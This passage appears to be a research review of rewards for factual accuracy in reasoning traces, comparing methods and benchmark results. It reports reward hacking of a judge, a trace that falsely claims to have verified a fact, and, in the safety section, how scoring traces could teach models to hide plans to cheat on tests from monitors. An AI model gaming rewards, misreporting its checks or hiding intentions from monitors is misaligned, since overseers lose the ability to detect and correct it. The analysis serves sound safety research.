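Hu and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 factual questions from HotpotQA and about 8,200 mathematics problems. They also trained the same models with GRPO and with FSPO, which had access to evidence. The table gives the average score on HaluEval-QA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA.

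| Model | Before training | GRPO | FSPO | SSC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.2 | 26.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.4 | 47.4 | 47.1 | 48.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 38.9 | 44.6 | 45.1 | 46.2 |

On these averages, SSC-GRPO beats GRPO by 1.3 to 1.6 points and at least matches FSPO, though it uses no evidence. Across all seven benchmarks, including mathematics, it leads GRPO by 1.7 to 3.5 points. But about two-thirds of the 3.5-point lead comes from AIME 2025, where the difference is five questions out of 30.

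A stronger agreement signal made the results worse. When Hu and colleagues raised the 0.05 in the formula to 0.2, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored below ordinary GRPO on three mathematics tests and tied with it on the fourth. Without the scaling and the clip, training collapsed. Errors by the judge may partly explain this. Hu and colleagues checked a sample of its labels against GPT-4.1's and found that 24 to 29% of the contradictions it reported were not contradictions. Running the judge also made each training step 43 to 46% slower.

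After SSC-GRPO training, the share of problems with an error on a known fact fell from 22.8% to 16.9%. The baseline is the untrained model, so some or all of the drop could come from ordinary reinforcement learning. The analysis also covers only traces with wrong answers, which leaves out cases like rollout A.

### Falsehoods that every sample repeats

The second Curie group shows the main weakness of using agreement to test truth, which is that samples can agree on a wrong answer. *SAC3* (2023) gives a real example, in which ChatGPT consistently answered incorrectly when asked whether pi is smaller than 3.2. A true answer can also look suspicious because the other samples disagree with it.

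How often a model repeats the same error depends on the subject. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked 16 models the same multiple-choice questions with differently structured prompts. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, the models often changed their answers, and most of the errors looked random. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, most errors persisted. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, chose the same option under every prompt on 77.1% of TruthfulQA questions, but its average accuracy was only 20.1%, so it gave the same wrong answer every time on at least 57% of the questions. These are mostly older models choosing from fixed options, so the percentage doesn't apply to a current model's reasoning trace. The results do suggest that agreement among a model's answers is least useful for popular misconceptions.

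Making the model larger may not reduce the errors it repeats across samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each question and counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

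Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, which detects errors by measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. SSC-GRPO compares rollouts from only one model. Adding rollouts from another model family would expose more of the errors that the first model repeats, but not the misconceptions that both models learned from similar text.

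### Signals from inside the model

A model's internal activity can carry information that its repeated answers don't. Tan and colleagues trained probes on this activity to predict whether an answer was wrong. On self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, the probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset. Adding a probe of a second model's activity as that model processed the same answer raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.93. The probes need answers labelled right or wrong, and Tan and colleagues used them only to detect errors, not to train the answering model.

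Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, used an internal signal in training. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can extract a next-token prediction from each one. Their reasoning score for a step is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions of several late layers and those of the final layer. They interpret a high score as deep reasoning and a low score as shallow pattern-matching. In a test on mathematics problems with irrelevant phrases added, steps where the phrases had misled the model got lower scores.

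Very high scores also turned out to be a bad sign. These often came from steps where the model "corrected" something that was already right. The training method, GRPO-R, therefore ignores scores above a cutoff. It uses the remaining scores to shift credit between steps, through a technique called potential-based reward shaping:

shaped reward = reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Φ is the negative of the scaled reasoning score, or zero above the cutoff, and γ is a discount factor. The shaping terms largely cancel over a whole trace, so in theory they don't change which behaviour earns the most reward. The best policy under the outcome reward can still include a false step if that step doesn't affect the answer.

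Sun and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,000 mathematics problems. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model scored 78.8% on MATH-500 with GRPO-R, compared with 77.0% with GRPO. On the Diamond set of GPQA, a science benchmark, it scored 41.4% with GRPO-R and 35.9% with GRPO. On GPQA's extended set, which contains the Diamond questions, it scored 35.7% with GRPO-R and 35.9% with GRPO.

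These results have little bearing on factuality rewards because they measure only correct answers, not false statements in the traces. The score measures how much the late layers change a prediction, not whether the prediction is true, so a model that recalls "Warsaw" and "Kraków" equally easily could get a similar score for both.

### A reward model that can disagree with its sources

A separate reward model can use knowledge from its own training to assess a step that the available documents don't settle. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, the Thinking-supervised Reward Model (TRM), trained at the Chinese company Tencent. For each sentence, TRM first assesses whether the documents support it, then reasons about what that implies, and finally assesses separately whether the sentence is correct.

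Ma and colleagues give the example of a model asked when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The document gives the novel's publication date as 1949, and the model answers that Orwell wrote it in 1949. They say he wrote it in 1948, so the answer misuses an accurate source. In the Curie example, the same procedure could mark "Poland's capital is Warsaw" as correct but unsupported by a page about Curie's childhood. FARCA would reduce the credit for that claim.

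The reward model learned this distinction from expensive human labels. Annotators marked 93,322 sentences from answers to real search queries, first for support and then for correctness. When judging correctness, they could search the web, and they wrote a short reason for each verdict. Ma and colleagues trained the reward model to imitate these judgments, then trained it further with GRPO. Rewarding only correct verdicts during GRPO made the model worse at finding errors, because 87% of the sentences were correct. It improved only when the researchers added a bonus for catching an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one.

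Even the final version misses many errors or flags many correct sentences. Its F1 score on incorrect sentences, which combines precision and recall, was 0.345, compared with 0.319 for an ordinary process reward model. Marking every sentence as incorrect would score about 0.22.

Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with TRM alone and with TRM plus a preference model that scored how useful an answer was. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to 94 difficult search queries and 100 questions from CRUD, a public Chinese dataset.

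| Reward used in training | Fully correct answers, search queries (of 94) | Correct sentences | Fully correct answers, CRUD (of 100) | Correct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 88.8% | 66 | 90.8% |
| Preference model | 53 | 86.7% | 76 | 91.8% |
| TRM | 50 | 88.8% | 84 | 89.5% |
| Both | 59 | 91.6% | 86 | 94.9% |

TRM alone barely changed the results on the difficult queries. On CRUD, it produced 18 more fully correct answers, but the average share of correct sentences fell slightly, so the remaining flawed answers must have become much worse, with about 34% of their sentences correct instead of 73%. Shorter answers could explain this, because a short answer is more likely to be entirely right or mostly wrong.

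Combining TRM with a preference model gave the best result on every measure in the table, so TRM seems to add something. The experiment doesn't show that judging support first caused the improvement, because Ma and colleagues didn't train the same model with an ordinary process reward model. They also scored only sentences in the answer, so the effect on a reasoning trace is unknown.

### Evidence that the model finds for itself

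A search agent is a model that can query a search engine while it reasons. It cycles through a thought, a search and the retrieved passages until it gives an answer. The next thought can be checked against these passages, so nobody has to match evidence to the question in advance.

At Amazon, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured three links in this process:

- whether each search follows from the thought before it,
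- whether each thought makes proper use of the passages just retrieved,
- whether the last thought supports the final answer.

They call all three "faithfulness", but each one compares pieces of text, and none measures trace faithfulness.

Existing agents trained only on answers usually searched for the information they had identified as missing in their thoughts, but they made less use of the results. On HotpotQA, a Claude model judged that 56.4% of the thoughts of one such agent, Search-R1, made proper use of the passages. A version with an added reward for correct formatting answered about as many questions correctly (43.6% compared with 43.3%), but only 23.6% of its thoughts passed the same check. It often started the next search without discussing the passages it had just found.

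#### Rewarding the links

Xu and colleagues' training method, VERITAS, adds two small terms to the answer reward:

R = answer + 0.05 × (use of the passages) + 0.02 × (support for the answer).

The researchers left out the first link because the agents already did well on it. A 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 24,000 labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judges the use of passages. It agreed with a human annotator, one of the researchers, on 91 of 100 examples. The check on the final answer only looks for the answer's words in the last thought.

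The agent trains on answers alone for the first pass through the data, then the extra terms increase gradually over the next half pass. The table shows percentages averaged over seven question sets for agents built on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Reward | Right answers | Thoughts that use the passages | Answers found in the last thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Answer + use of passages | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
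| Answer + support for answer | 43.9 | 65.2 | 86.5 |
| All three terms | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |
| Answer + use of passages, from the start | 43.3 | 76.6 | not given |

Rewarding the use of passages improved the link to the final answer as much as rewarding that link directly, and it also raised accuracy by 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues re-ran this version with three random seeds and got accuracies of 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%, so the improvement is small but fairly stable.

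The improvement in the thoughts is less certain, because Xu and colleagues measured it with the same 14-billion-parameter judge that supplied the reward. The agent may have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. The share of thoughts that used the passages also rose unevenly, from 76.2% to 93.3% on NaturalQuestions but only from 34.9% to 35.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires combining facts.

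When the extra reward applied from the start, the judge gave the thoughts its highest scores, but the agent answered fewer questions correctly than when the reward was introduced gradually. Xu and colleagues call this reward hacking and suggest that the early reward limited the agent's exploration. Accuracy was still no lower than with the answer-only reward, so the thoughts might really have used the passages better without leading to more correct answers. Checking those traces with a different judge would help settle this.

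Searching also makes accuracy depend partly on the sources, because a thought that repeats a false claim from a retrieved page still earns the reward for using the passage.

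## Is it enough to check the facts in the final answer?

Checking the facts in the final answer may be enough for someone who reads only that answer. Rewards based on these checks have made long answers considerably more accurate, and an experiment that also checked every claim in the reasoning trace found no consistent benefit. But these studies did not measure whether the traces became more accurate, so someone who relies on the reasoning can take little reassurance from them. Safety is another reason not to grade the trace, because developers read it to catch misbehaviour.

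Checking the answer covers more of the reasoning when the answer is long. If rollouts A and B in the Curie example both answer only "Warsaw", the checker can't tell them apart. If each explains its answer, A includes the false claim that Curie was born in Kraków, which the checker can detect. The checker still misses false steps that the model leaves out of its answer.

### Meta's reward for long answers

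Researchers at Meta trained a model this way in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, released in August 2025 and published at the ICML conference in 2026. They had found that, on average across six benchmarks of long answers, 44.7% of the claims in DeepSeek-R1's answers were supported, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The figures were 38.3% for QwQ-32B and 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B.

Their method checks the facts in the answer but does not score the content of the trace. A verifier called VeriScore extracts the checkable claims from the answer, searches Google for evidence on each one and judges whether the evidence supports it. The training questions therefore don't need matched passages. The researchers cut the time to check an answer from about two minutes to under five seconds by sending the requests in parallel, though the checking alone used 32 H100 GPUs.

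An output in the wrong format scores −1. Otherwise, if the answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, the reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·(1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0).

The first term is close to the share of supported claims, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If A and B each state all three of their claims in the answer, A gets 2/4 = 0.50 and B gets 3/4 = 0.75. If both write only "Warsaw", each gets 1/2.

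This term alone favours short, safe answers. An answer with 10 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.91, while one with 40 out of 50 scores 0.78, despite having four times as many supported claims. The second term rewards the number of supported claims on a logarithmic scale, so each extra claim adds less than the one before. With natural logarithms, the longer answer scores higher overall once λ is above about 0.095.

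The detail term also makes the model more likely to include doubtful claims. When λ is 0, adding a claim to the 40-out-of-50 answer raises the expected reward only if the claim has at least a 78% chance of being supported. When λ is 0.1, a 70% chance is enough.

Neither term checks whether the answer addresses the question. In an early experiment, the model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then offered information about immigration law instead, and listed many correct facts. The third term is meant to prevent this. The untrained model writes its own answer and picks the better of the two, and the new answer earns μ if it is picked.

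The table scores three invented answers. It assumes that the two on-topic answers beat the reference and the off-topic one doesn't.

| Answer | First term only | λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 claims supported, on topic | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| 40 of 50 claims supported, on topic | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| 60 of 60 claims supported, off topic | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.39 |

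With the relevance bonus, the short answer scores higher than the off-topic one when λ is 0 or 0.01. When λ is 0.1, the detail term outweighs the bonus and the off-topic answer scores higher again. The 40-out-of-50 answer doesn't score higher than the off-topic one in any of these cases, so the bonus discourages padding but doesn't rule it out.

### More accurate answers, mostly without the detail term

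The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write traces by training it to imitate its own most precise responses to 3,000 questions. They then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 more. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their main model uses μ = 0.1 and λ = 0, which switches off the detail term.

The table compares this model with the original Llama. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

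| Benchmark | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
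| Average | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

The average hallucination rate, here the share of claims without support, fell by 23.1 percentage points, and the number of supported claims rose by 23%. Accuracy improved on every benchmark, but the number of supported claims barely changed on LongFact and FAVA, while Factory-Hard contributed about two-fifths of the total increase. Factory-Hard is also the only benchmark where GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not, so some of the added facts there may not have been useful.

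Almost half of the accuracy gain came before reinforcement learning. After the imitation stage, 55.9% of the model's claims were supported, though it made fewer supported claims per answer (17.5) than the original model. GRPO then raised both figures.

Training with parts of the reward removed gives a clearer picture of what each term does.

| Reward terms | λ | μ | Claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
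|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The detail term was added out of concern that the precision term alone would make answers less detailed, but with precision alone, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer. Relevance suffered, however, as GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding the detail term raised both factuality measures, so this model would have ranked first on factuality alone, but its win rate fell to 36.9%. The researchers found that its answers included general statements that were true but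 had little to do with the question.

The relevance term fixed most of the problem but lowered precision by 1.6 points. It also explains much of the advantage that *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports over Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pre-collected pairs of better and worse responses. The DPO model had almost the same share of supported claims, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. The researchers had chosen its pairs for precision and limited differences in length, but had not tested for relevance. GRPO with the precision term alone had a win rate of 43.5%, so about 11 of the 16.6 points between DPO and the main model came with the relevance term.

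All these factuality scores come from automatic checkers. The researchers used different models to check facts during training and evaluation, which makes it less likely that the trained model merely learned one checker's quirks. But both checkers follow the same VeriScore procedure, and no human checked the results.

### Did Meta's traces become more accurate?

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* does not report how many claims in the traces were true. The researchers measured the length of the traces, which rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. They also used a Llama model to label the strategies in the traces. Common strategies were synthesis, summary, explanation, definition and comparison, whereas traces for mathematics and coding rely more on calculation and backtracking. When asked to rate how much each trace helped with the answer, the same model gave nearly all of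 them 9 out of 10, and the researchers doubted that it could judge this reliably.

The traces may have improved. In the published example, about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the trace reads like a draft of the answer. The year 1736, the street address, the link with New York University and the use of insulin coma therapy all appear in both. When the trace serves as a draft, rewarding accurate answers also favours accurate traces, because a false date in the trace will usually reach the answer and lower the score.

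The same trace contains a claim that a check on the answer would miss. After giving the address, the model writes that it should be correct, "as I've verified it before", but the model had no search tool and could not have looked the address up. The answer repeats the address without this claim.

The experiment also can't show how much the reasoning contributed to the gains, because its comparisons don't include a model trained with the same reward to answer without a trace.

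### Checking all of the trace, none of it, or a summary

A more direct test of whether the trace needs checking comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. Working at Peking University and the Chinese company Xiaomi, they compared three ways of choosing the text for the fact-checker:

- every claim in the trace,
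- only the final answer, with the trace ignored,
- a short summary that the model writes of its own reasoning.

Some of the training questions for long answers were about a long web document included in the prompt. For the rest, the model had to answer from memory, while the fact-checker had documents that the model didn't. An answer earned 1 if every claim had support and 0 otherwise, minus small penalties for faulty formatting and for giving little information.

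Checking the whole trace took a lot of computation and gave mixed results. It helped on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of questions about a supplied document, and hurt on LongFact, where the model answers from memory. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fact-checker may mistake tentative steps, or steps the model later corrects, for final claims. A trace might read "Curie was born in Kraków. No, that was where she applied for a post. She was born in Warsaw." The trace ends with the correct birthplace, but the fact-checker can still extract the first sentence and mark it false. If the all-or-nothing rule applied to the trace, that one sentence would cancel the credit for everything else.

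This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the fact-checker's instructions suggest another. The fact-checker is told to be extremely strict, to use no outside knowledge and to count a sentence as unsupported unless it can find a clear passage that supports it. A trace usually covers more than an answer does, so it is likely to include true background facts that the fact-checker would count as unsupported because the documents don't mention them. This matters less when the model can see the document and stay close to it, which would fit the benefit on FACTS Grounding and the harm on LongFact. Better recognition of tentative steps would help with the first problem, and better evidence with the second.

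Some tentative steps also deserve a penalty. Zhao and colleagues found that a model could begin with "maybe in 2005" and then settle on a wrong date. Unlike a single score for the whole trace, a method that gives each claim its own credit, as FARCA does, could discourage the first guess and still reward a later correction.

#### Leaving the trace unscored or scoring a summary

After this comparison, the researchers dropped whole-trace scoring and tested the other two versions more fully. Each cell below gives figures for the untrained model, the model trained with the trace unscored, and the model trained with a scored summary, in that order.

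| Model and benchmark | Answers with no unsupported claim (%) | Claims supported (%) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 35.0 / 82.3 / 79.4 | 85.2 / 95.4 / 94.0 | 14.2 / 6.2 / 5.4 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 1.0 / 21.2 / 10.0 | 19.1 / 32.7 / 27.2 | 19.7 / 9.6 / 11.3 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 32.0 / 43.0 / 51.5 | 84.7 / 90.5 / 91.2 | 23.3 / 15.9 / 15.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 47.1 / 82.4 / 79.4 | 83.6 / 92.6 / 93.1 | 8.5 / 4.5 / 4.2 |
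| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 5.0 / 44.0 / 44.2 | 28.7 / 52.2 / 75.7 | 16.6 / 5.2 / 8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 38.0 / 74.7 / 73.0 | 89.9 / 96.2 / 97.3 | 22.6 / 11.2 / 14.7 |

Wang and colleagues prefer scoring the summary because they consider its results more balanced. The table only weakly supports that choice. Leaving the trace unscored produced more answers with no unsupported claim in four of the six rows, while scoring the summary produced a higher share of supported claims in four. Most of the differences are small, and the FActScore and LongFact tests used 100 questions each. Wang and colleagues describe the unscored version's gain on FACTS Grounding as marginal, but in the table it is larger than the gain from scoring the summary for both models.

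The clearest evidence for the summary comes from Qwen3-4B on FActScore, where the summary raised the share of supported claims from 52.2% to 75.7% while the model also made more claims. MiMo-7B showed the opposite result on the same benchmark, so it is hard to say that the summary itself caused the improvement.

A good summary score is also weak evidence that the full trace is accurate, because the model writes the summary and can omit a false step from it, just as it can from the answer. The comparison therefore shows which text is useful to reward for improving the answer, but not how many false claims remain in the reasoning.

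#### Accuracy through saying less

Both versions made answers much shorter, unlike Meta's. For Qwen3-4B on LongFact, the number of supported claims per answer (total claims times the share with support) fell from about 20 to 11 with the trace unscored and to 14 with the scored summary. It rose in only one of the twelve comparisons with an untrained model, the summary version of Qwen3-4B on FActScore. Some of the change comes from refusals, which count as fully correct because they contain no claims. The trained Qwen models declined about 30% of the FActScore questions.

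The all-or-nothing rule encourages short answers. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported. An answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance of earning the point, and one with 10 claims has a 60% chance. Cutting the answer in half therefore raises the expected reward by 0.24, which is more than the maximum penalty of 0.2 for giving little information.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep answers detailed. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. They suspect the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the original model's answers contained so many errors. Rewarding the number of claims directly made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the options they tried, on all three benchmarks. Meta's relevance term, which also compares each answer with the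 original model's, was associated with more supported claims, so the effect of such a term seems to depend on the rest of the reward.

### Rewarding a trace that agrees with its answer

A grader can also read the trace without checking its facts. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models to answer from supplied documents, cite them, and refuse when the documents don't contain the answer. Their main reward covers only the final response, giving credit for correct statements, correct citations and appropriate refusals.

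Training with that reward raised Trust-Score, the average of three scores for correct answers, correct refusals and good citations, by an average of 11.5 points for reasoning models and 7.0 points for versions of the same models that answer directly. This is further evidence that a model can learn to use its reasoning well when the reward depends only on the response.

But traces and responses sometimes disagreed. When the question was who had scored the most goals in world football, one trace went through the candidates and ended with "So, the answer is Josef Bican with 805 goals". The final response was an apology stating that the search results contained no answer.

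To discourage such mismatches, Sim and colleagues added a process reward based on how strongly the trace supports the final decision to answer or refuse. This support is scored by a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. In tests with two models on three datasets, agreement between trace and decision rose by an average of 8%, but Trust-Score fell by an average of 1.2%, dropping in five of the six model-dataset pairs.

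The process reward therefore did roughly what its designers intended, though it made the responses slightly worse. The gain in agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers measured it with the same kind of judgment they rewarded. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is true. In rollout A, the model wrongly writes that Curie was born in Kraków, then writes that Poland's capital is Warsaw and answers "Warsaw". This trace supports the decision to answer as well as B's does.

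A model can also raise its agreement score either by basing its response on its reasoning or by choosing a response first and then writing a trace to match. In the football example, a model taking the second approach would write that the documents contain no answer, which would remove the visible contradiction but keep the mistaken refusal.

### The safety case for leaving traces unscored

Developers use traces to watch for misbehaviour as well as to improve answers. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a second language model reads the traces and flags signs of cheating, such as a plan to subvert the tests in a coding task. This works because models often write out such plans in their traces. Rewarding or penalizing a model for the content of its traces can make them less informative to these monitors, since the model may learn to leave out such plans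 and still cheat. OpenAI therefore recommended against strong optimization pressure directly on the traces of frontier models, though it hoped later research would find a way to apply it safely.

OpenAI's more recent guidance, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), goes further. It sets out initial guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. OpenAI expects to revise this recommendation, and developers' practices vary. DeepSeek's safety reward for R1, for example, covered the reasoning trace.

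A developer that followed this guideline could use Meta's reward, which needs only the answer. It could not use KnowRL, FSPO, FARCA or the process reward from Sim and colleagues, because their graders all read the trace.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and says that the company evaluates it during training and before deployment. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI found a decline in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. Such a decline can have many causes, so it is not evidence about factuality rewards.

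### Is a reward for true claims different?

Someone who favours factuality rewards can reply that these rewards don't target what monitors look for. Penalising a model for stating a plan to cheat directly encourages it to hide the plan, whereas penalising it for writing that Curie was born in Kraków encourages it to get her birthplace right. A fact-checker should ignore a plan to cheat, because the plan isn't a claim about the world that Wikipedia could confirm or refute.

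The reply is partly convincing, but its strength depends on how a method treats sentences that aren't factual claims. FSPO gives them a neutral label, but Gui and colleagues' method penalizes plans in a failed rollout. That penalty could teach a model to write fewer plans of any kind, including those that would be useful to a monitor.

Even a method that scores only factual claims can encourage a model to hide its guesses. The model can avoid the penalty for "Curie was born in Kraków" by correcting the belief, or by leaving the guess out of the trace and writing only the safe claims around it. In the second case, the factuality score rises, but the reader can no longer see that the answer began with a guess. Evidence that traces became better supported under these rewards often doesn't show whether the model corrected its beliefs or hid its guesses.

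Wang and colleagues mention the risk that scoring a trace could encourage undesirable behaviour, but they measured accuracy, and neither they nor Sim and colleagues measured monitorability. To test it properly, researchers would train two copies of a model on tasks where cheating is possible, give only one a factuality reward on its trace, and compare how often a monitor catches each copy when it cheats. If the monitor did equally well on both, the reply would be much stronger. Without that result, the difference between rewarding true claims and penalizing intentions is a reasonable argument for running the test, but not for assuming that the reward is safe.

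Training still shapes the reasoning trace when the trace is not scored, because its tokens share the rollout's advantage. But the model cannot earn more reward by wording the trace to suit a grader.

### What a factually clean trace can leave out

Even if a factuality reward removed every false claim and did no harm to monitoring, the trace might still not show how the model reached its answer. This is unusually visible in Bican's case, where the trace settled on an answer but the model then refused to answer, so something other than the stated conclusion determined the refusal. Checking the trace's claims about football records would not have revealed this.

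The mismatch is harder to see when the trace and the answer agree. If the answer in rollout B didn't depend on the three true sentences in its trace, the trace would still receive a full score. This matters in practice because Yu and colleagues found that answers didn't depend on the trace in many tasks.

Fact-checkers also have trouble with claims a model makes about itself. If a model claims to have verified Bellevue Hospital's address, a web search would find the address but no record of the check. Depending on the extractor, the claim might be discarded as impossible to verify, or it might pass because the address is right.

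A factuality score covers only the claims a reasoning trace contains, so a trace that omits the real reason for an answer can still get a perfect score. These omissions may be the most important gaps. In OpenAI's example, a model that intends to cheat is easier to monitor if it writes that intention down.

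## Do factuality rewards cost reasoning ability?

Factuality rewards have not clearly made any model worse at mathematics or science, but most of the tests are too small to detect a loss of a few points. The reported gains are also hard to attribute to the rewards, because the models that gained the most had also trained on thousands of mathematics problems.

Factuality rewards could weaken reasoning. A model that learns to refuse may give up on hard problems it could have solved, and one that learns to avoid unsupported statements may stop trying out ideas. KnowRL's outputs became much shorter during training. Ren and colleagues think the model cut only pointless guessing about facts it didn't know and kept its long reasoning for problems that need it. KnowRL's scores on science and mathematics are the main test of that claim.

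### KnowRL's science and mathematics scores

KnowRL's training questions were all factual, so extra mathematics practice can't have offset a loss of reasoning ability. Ren and colleagues tested the models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2025, which has 30 competition problems. They ran each test once with the model always choosing its most likely next token. For every model except the 14B one, they also ran each test five times with random sampling and averaged the scores.

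| Model, before → after KnowRL | GPQA, one run | GPQA, average of five | AIME, one run | AIME, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.91 → 36.87 | 45.45 → 46.97 | 30.00 → 33.33 | 29.33 → 34.00 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview | 37.37 → 42.42 | 44.95 → 48.89 | 26.67 → 36.67 | 34.67 → 38.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.97 → 51.01 | – | 40.00 → 36.67 | – |

The 7B DeepSeek model lost 4 points on GPQA in the single run but gained 1.5 in the five-run average. Chance could easily produce both results. If a model would get a share p of all similar questions right, its score on a sample of n questions typically misses that share by about

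√(p(1 − p)/n).

This sampling error is about 3.5 points for a score of 41% on GPQA's 198 questions and about 8 points for a score of 30% on AIME's 30. A single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the DeepSeek model's rise from 30.00 to 33.33 means it solved one more problem. The difference between two scores includes the error of both, so its error would be about 5 points on GPQA and 12 on AIME if the two errors were independent. The real figures are probably somewhat smaller, because both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. Even so, no single-run change in the table is convincing by itself.

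The untrained models' scores also varied a lot. Skywork scored 37.37 on GPQA in the single run and 7.6 points higher, 44.95, in the five-run average, though the change in sampling method may explain part of the difference. Self-Refine, a prompting method in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, raised Skywork's single-run AIME score from 26.67 to 36.67, the same gain that KnowRL produced.

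Averaging five runs reduces the random variation in the model's answers, but not the effect of which 30 problems the test happens to contain. The DeepSeek model's AIME average rose from 44 right answers in 150 attempts to 51. Even if every attempt were independent, the error in this kind of comparison would be about 5 percentage points on AIME and 2 on GPQA. All four averages went up, which makes a large loss unlikely, but the DeepSeek model's results are still compatible with a loss of 2 or 3 points on GPQA.

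#### Did the factual term help or hurt?

Ren and colleagues also tested TruthRL's reward, which scores only the answer, in the same training setup. In the five-run results, KnowRL scored higher with both 7B models, by about 2.6 points on GPQA and by 2.7 and 4.7 points on AIME. Scoring the trace therefore doesn't seem to have hurt reasoning compared with scoring only the answer, although the two rewards also treat refusals differently.

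Imitation reduced accuracy more than reinforcement learning did. When the same models learned to copy DeepSeek-R1's traces and answers on the factual questions, the DeepSeek model's GPQA average fell from 45.45 to 38.28 and Skywork's from 44.95 to 39.39. Training on factual questions can therefore reduce accuracy in science, but both reinforcement learning methods avoided most or all of that loss. All these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training every weight might change the model's other abilities more.

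Ren and colleagues go further and conclude that the factual term improves reasoning. They base this on single runs with parts of the reward removed.

| Reward for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 39.39 | 30.00 |
| Format and factual terms | 47.47 | 40.00 |
| Format and answer terms | 38.89 | 40.00 |
| All three terms (KnowRL) | 36.87 | 33.33 |

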